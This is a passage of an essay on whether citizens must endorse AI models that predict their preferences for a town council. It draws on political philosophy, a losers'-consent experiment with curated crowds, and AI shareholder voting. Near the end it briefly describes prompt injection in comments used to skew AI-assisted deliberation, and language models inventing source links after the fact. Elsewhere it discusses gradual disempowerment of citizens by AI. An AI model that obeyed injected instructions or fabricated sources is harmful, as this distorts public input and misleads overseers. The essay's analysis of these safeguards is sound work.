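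A survey can independently check the system's plans only if the council doesn't also use it to search for a plan that passes. Suppose a worthless plan has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the council tests 20 such plans, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An independent office could reduce this risk by keeping the questions secret and limiting how many plans the council may submit.

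## Whether citizens must endorse the model

Suppose the council's preference model passes every test. The independent office confirms that it predicts what residents say, what they do and what they would say after a weekend of briefing, and that it is as accurate for renters as for owners. The model recommends the bus lane. But the council built it from old surveys and ticket records, and never asked residents for permission to make decisions this way.

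In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer called Multivac interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. If Multivac never makes a mistake, everyone else gets the government they would have voted for. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, those people have lost by not voting.

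### Four things to endorse

An endorsement is a citizen's acceptance, which she can withdraw. A resident could accept any of these four things and still object to another:

| What she accepts | In the town | What she may still object to |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | The council builds the bus lane | The council used her travel records to reach it |
| The description of herself | "Drives daily, but would switch if a bus came every six minutes" | The council gives her neighbours too little weight |
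| The method | Interview residents, predict their views and count each person once | The prediction about her is wrong |
| The institution | A data office under a councillor whom voters can dismiss | The office has picked a bad method |

If every resident had to endorse the decision, one driver could block the bus lane, so no government could meet that requirement on a contested question. A resident can be asked to endorse the description of herself, because she knows a good deal about herself and can reject an error without overruling anyone else. A method or an institution applies to the whole town, so residents can endorse it only collectively, usually by majority, and some will have to live under a method they voted against.

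A resident who opposed the lane may still think the town decided fairly. Political scientists call this "losers' consent", and democracies depend on it because every vote has a losing side.

### Being right and being in charge

Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference by other people, from positive freedom, being one's own master. Positive freedom becomes a dangerous idea when someone divides the self in two, because a ruler can then coerce the actual person and claim to be freeing her "real" self. Berlin described how thinkers had identified this "real" self with reason, or with whatever would satisfy her in the long run, and contrasted it with her impulses and "lower" nature.

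Berlin accepted that coercing someone for her own good may benefit her. He objected to the further claim that she has "really" chosen what the ruler imposes and so isn't being coerced. Suppose the council fines a woman for parking in the bus lane. If it argues that the lane is good for her health, she can dispute the evidence. But suppose it says that the fine carries out her own will, because a model of her informed self supports the lane. Then she has no way to reply, since the council can take any objection as confirmation that she isn't yet her informed self.

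In a 1962 television interview, Berlin added that people who care mainly about governing themselves may accept any amount of control from rulers who sympathise with them or understand their interests. With a good preference model, a government can understand its citizens' interests in this way.

Berlin's warning applies mainly to models of authentic preferences. The philosopher David Estlund made an argument that also applies to models of stated preferences. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), he said it was a fallacy to reason from "I'm right about what the law should be" to "Therefore I should rule". Similarly, knowing what someone wants does not give you the right to act on it. An estate agent might be certain that a client would accept $300,000 for her house, but that does not entitle him to sign the contract for her.

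In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also argued that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed with the second point in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) and said that some bosses can be legitimate. Estlund's argument therefore requires a justification that reasonable citizens could accept, but it doesn't require every citizen to accept the model. The model's accuracy isn't enough if some of those reasonable citizens can reasonably doubt it.

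They usually can. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, observes that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise.

Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* separates the missing justification into two parts, legitimacy and authority. A state is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. It has authority if its commands create duties. A legitimate council may collect the parking fine, and if it also has authority, the driver does wrong by parking in the lane even when nobody is watching. A prediction that most residents want the lane doesn't by itself establish either legitimacy or authority.

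Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) requires less than agreement. Representatives may depart from people's wishes, but only if they can explain why those wishes don't match the people's interests. If the model predicts that an opponent of the lane would support it once informed, the council should be able to tell her what she has missed, for instance that the bus will come every six minutes rather than twice an hour. A council that can offer only a score of 0.83 fails Pitkin's test. The opponent may still object after hearing a good explanation, but she can then respond to the council's reasons.

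The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not living at the mercy of someone else's will, even a kind one. He thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom if citizens can force it to follow their shared "avowable" interests, meaning interests they recognise or would recognise without much effort. A driver who says "fair enough" when she learns how the lane would improve the air near the school has an avowable interest in cleaner air. An interest she would recognise only after years of new experiences is not avowable.

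Pettit also requires "a system of collective control in which individuals equally share" (quoted by Revel and Pénigaud). If the council follows the model but could ignore it without consequences, residents get what they want only because of the council's goodwill, however accurate the model is.

### Institutions that act without asking

Courts and central banks are counterexamples to a strict endorsement requirement. A judge may free a defendant whom most of the public would convict, and a central bank may raise interest rates when most borrowers would vote against it. Few people think either lacks the authority to do so.

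Central banks and courts show that citizens needn't endorse each decision, but both examples depend on earlier approval of the institution. Elected politicians typically give a central bank a narrow task, such as keeping inflation near 2%, and anyone can check whether it succeeds. Courts publish their reasons and usually allow appeals. Berlin wrote that where people agree on ends, only technical questions remain. A central bank with a fixed target comes fairly close to that, but the residents of the main street disagree about ends. A council that relies on a preference model also claims to know what residents want, which a court doesn't claim about the people it sentences. This gives residents a special reason to ask to see the description and dispute it.

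People may also endorse the wrong system. Ellis and Huang's participants were not significantly better than chance at picking the more accurate of two AI agents, and a town voting between two preference models might do no better. This is a good reason to publish independent accuracy tests before the vote, but a weaker reason to cancel it, because residents would also be deciding who may use the model and for what.

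The most serious difficulty is that an endorsement is itself a stated preference. A resident may tick "I accept" just to reach the bus timetable on the next page, or because a chatbot flattered her. A recent experiment suggests that people may also endorse a process because it presents its results attractively.

### An experiment on losing

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could help people accept decisions they disliked. They had 181 Americans vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strong priority for domestic job applicants over foreign ones. Before voting, about half of them spoke with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes.

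Within each half, some participants then saw a display of interviewees, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. The predictions were 82% accurate on average. These participants opened three profiles from across the range and could hear recordings of those people describing their experiences. The other participants saw no display.

Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them. To make this believable, the researchers had selected the people each participant saw, so that supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it and opponents saw one that mostly supported it.

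Among participants who hadn't been interviewed, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and reported understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, though the statistical evidence for that was weaker. Support for the policies didn't measurably change, so the display apparently made the outcome more acceptable to people on the losing side without changing their views of the policies.

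The interview made people feel more heard but weakened the effect of the display. Among interviewed participants, the display raised trust by only an estimated 0.18 or so standard deviations (0.71 minus 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested and reacted more negatively to losing. Residents whom a council interviews at length may therefore be less willing to accept a decision they oppose. The comparison between interviewed and other participants is less secure than the one between people who did and didn't see the display, because the interviewed participants had to come back a week later, while the researchers recruited the others separately.

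The decisions were imaginary. The participants without a display saw little more than the result, so almost any explanation might have helped. The study also can't show whether the voices, the numbers or the life stories accounted for most of the effect.

The result casts doubt on treating trust as proof of legitimacy, because trust rose even though the researchers had selected the crowd to fit the outcome. One participant said in a follow-up interview that they had suspected the vote percentages weren't real, but that hearing their own recording had convinced them the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but they weren't a fair sample. The researchers had a good reason to select them, since they wanted to give everyone a comparable loss, but a government could use the same technique to win acceptance for a decision it had already made.

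Some participants wanted to know why a proposal had failed, to suggest changes and to vote again, all of which would make such a trick harder. One complained, much as Pitkin would have, that "because the majority of people supported this" was not a reason.

### Permission that people can take back

General authorisation is a more modest requirement. Citizens approve a method and an institution once, let the institution make particular decisions, and keep the power to withdraw approval.

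Many investors already delegate in roughly this way. People who own shares through a mutual fund usually let the fund's manager vote on company proposals, such as those on climate policy. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have introduced programmes that let investors choose how the manager should vote. Investors pick from a short list of policies, such as a standard policy, one that stresses environmental and social goals, and one that follows a religious tradition. In Vanguard's pilot, only 2% of eligible investors opted in. The other 98% may have trusted the manager, not cared, or never read the message, so their silence is poor evidence of endorsement.

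The paper proposes giving each investor an AI representative that learns her preferences and votes for her. If $v_i$ is investor $i$'s share of the fund and $\pi_i$ is the predicted probability that she supports a proposal, the fund's estimate of total support is

$$\text{support} = \sum_i v_i\,\pi_i$$

Suppose three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and a model predicts that they would vote yes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Weighted by ownership, support is 61%. But if the fund first rounds each prediction to a yes or a no, only the largest investor counts as a yes, and the vote is tied. The proposal allows either calculation, and an investor who has agreed to "AI voting" probably won't know which one she has authorised.

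The AI's job may also change after the investor has agreed to it. Fulay and colleagues hope that the representatives will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. The AI would then become less like a delegate and more like a trustee, although the investor authorised it to act as a delegate. A general authorisation should therefore state its purpose, and the fund should ask again if that purpose changes.

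Each representative would tell its investor how it had voted and why, and she could correct it. The paper acknowledges that the law is unclear about who would be responsible if the representative misrepresented her. Nobody has yet tried the scheme, and it may run into the problem it is meant to solve, since people who won't pick from a short list may not spend an hour explaining their values to a machine.

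An investor who dislikes the arrangement can also sell her shares, but a resident who withdraws her data still has to live with the bus lane, and she can remove the council only together with other voters. For a government, the power to revoke means little unless people can find out when the system fails, act before the damage is permanent, and have something to replace it with. If the council has dismissed the planners who used to draft bus timetables, residents may vote to switch the model off and find that nobody is left who can draft them.

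### Governments that need their citizens less

A government also needs a reason to obey when citizens withdraw their permission. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that states serve their people partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour, military service and everyday compliance with the law. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter even more than elections, the visible way for citizens to influence the state. Its example is "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens.

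If AI systems came to produce most of a country's wealth and do much of the work of its officials, police and soldiers, its government could come to depend less on its citizens. If residents pay 80% of a town's budget and a tenth of them stop paying in protest, the council loses 8% of its income. If a data centre pays 80% and residents pay the rest, the same protest costs the council 2%. The residents keep their votes but have less financial leverage over the council. If they also live on government payments funded by AI profits, the government gains economic power over them.

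A preference model doesn't fix this, however accurate it is, because a government can know what people want and still have no reason to provide it. Kulveit and his co-authors also warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. The council could use a model that identifies which residents are unhappy about the buses to improve the service, or to work out how bad the service can get before anyone protests.

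This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how far any government has moved. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such wealth if they are in place before it arrives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. But the argument bears on what governments do now even if it is wrong about the distant future. Citizens who want the power to revoke an AI system's authority should secure it while the government still needs their money and cooperation.

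### A compass, not a ruling

Revel and Pénigaud would let AI describe what the public thinks but would not make that description binding. They argue that there is no single collective will for a machine to discover, partly because defensible voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. For instance, when seven residents ranked the parking and two kinds of bus lane, the parking won on first choices, but the rush-hour lane won when points were awarded for each place. More data about the residents wouldn't settle which result is their will.

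They therefore want people to treat AI summaries as suggestions about which direction to take. They also value the gap between the public and any account of what it wants. A government that claimed a perfect account could silence its opponents in the name of a will they supposedly shared, which is close to what Berlin feared.

Revel and Pénigaud's proposed tool, an "AI Reflector", would put open questions to people in private and offer them facts, counterarguments and other people's experiences. It would then summarise where they agreed and where they couldn't. The summary would have democratic standing only if people, on reflection, recognised it as their own. Revel and Pénigaud think the tool might be more independent than a citizens' assembly, whose organisers choose the experts and set the pace, because it would have no gatekeepers "other than seemingly subservient" language models. This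 seems to overstate its independence, since whoever sets up the model influences which facts and counterarguments people see.

Revel and Pénigaud give three reasons why such a system shouldn't replace voting. One is that people can't give informed consent to rules they don't understand. People can see that each ballot counts once, but not how a language model weighs a thousand interviews. This is a good objection to language models but a weaker one to a simple published formula. It also applies to the AI Reflector, which they class as not interpretable. They can accept that only because its summaries aren't binding.

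They also argue that a language model can't answer for its decisions, because it can produce a plausible reason for almost any result and bears no moral responsibility for being wrong. A government could respond by making a politician responsible, as Albania's prime minister is for Diella. That helps if the politician can explain and defend the decision, but much less if he can only repeat what the system recommended.

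Finally, people might come to trust the system's judgement so much more than their own that nobody felt qualified to challenge it, which would make their permission unconditional in practice. Revel and Pénigaud call this a new form of epistocracy, the type of government that Brennan's simulated oracle was meant to provide. Even a system that only advises, such as the Emirati government's, poses the same danger if officials are afraid to disagree with it.

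### What safeguards can catch

Residents who can see their own profiles can find some of the errors in them. A woman may notice that hers still lists a car she sold last year. She can't tell whether a weight of 0.5 on bus minutes is right, so the council should translate it into choices: "We think you would give up the parking for a bus every six minutes, but not for one every twenty." In the experiment on losers' consent, interviewed participants who saw the display could open their own profile, read the passages it was based on and click "Disagree with prediction?". Residents can't find a mistake in how the council adds the profiles together this way, because each of them sees only their own.

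Corrections can also reveal a bias in the model. Suppose the council asks 200 randomly chosen residents to check their profiles. Thirty say the model wrongly lists them as opponents of the bus lane, and six say it wrongly lists them as supporters. The model is probably underestimating support. Some of the 36 may be exaggerating to help their side, so the council should look at other evidence too.

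The right to opt out protects people who don't want a profile at all, and a sudden rise in departures is a sign that the council is losing residents' trust. But departures can distort the result. If 540 of 1,000 residents support the lane, and 30% of supporters but only 10% of opponents leave, the model will include 378 supporters and 414 opponents, and the lane will lose. People who opt out need another way to take part, such as an ordinary ballot, so that they don't have to give up their vote to keep their privacy.

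If officials can trace a summary back to what people said, they can find claims that nobody made. The system has to record these links as it works, because Revel and Pénigaud warn that a language model asked to reconstruct them afterwards may invent them. Traceability can also expose tampering. Gudiño-Rosero studied prompt injection, text written to change a language model's behaviour, as a way to amplify some opinions or suppress others in AI-assisted deliberation. An official who reads the original comments on the bus lane should notice one that contains instructions to the software. But tracing each quotation to a real person wouldn't have exposed the selected crowds in the experiment, because every recording was authentic. To detect that selection, somebody has to compare the people shown with everyone who took part.

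A public vote on the method shows whether a majority will accept it. Residents could vote more sensibly if the council first published what the method would have recommended for its last ten decisions. The vote can't show that the model is accurate, and a majority may approve a method that works badly for a minority. The vote also needs a counting rule that nobody has voted on. Ordinary elections have the same problem, but voters already know the rule.

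An expiry date makes the permission lapse unless people renew it. Few people act when they don't have to, as Vanguard's 2% shows, so a permission that continued by default would keep the model running as long as residents stayed silent. If it expires after three years, the council has to make its case again. Profiles should expire too, since a resident who described what she wanted when she had a toddler may want something else when her child can take the bus alone. An expiry date doesn't detect errors by itself, so the council should publish a new accuracy test before each renewal vote. It also has to keep some planners in case residents vote no.

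Human override can catch problems the model had no information about, such as a bus being unable to make the turn by the church. It fails if officials approve everything. An auditor could test for this by mixing 20 obviously flawed recommendations in with the real ones, then stopping any approved ones from taking effect. If officials approve 18 of them, they are barely checking the recommendations. Officials can also misuse the override by rejecting whatever they personally dislike. The council should therefore publish its reason each time it overrules the model, along with whom the rejected plan would have helped. Residents will then be able to see if it keeps overruling plans that favour renters but never those that favour owners.
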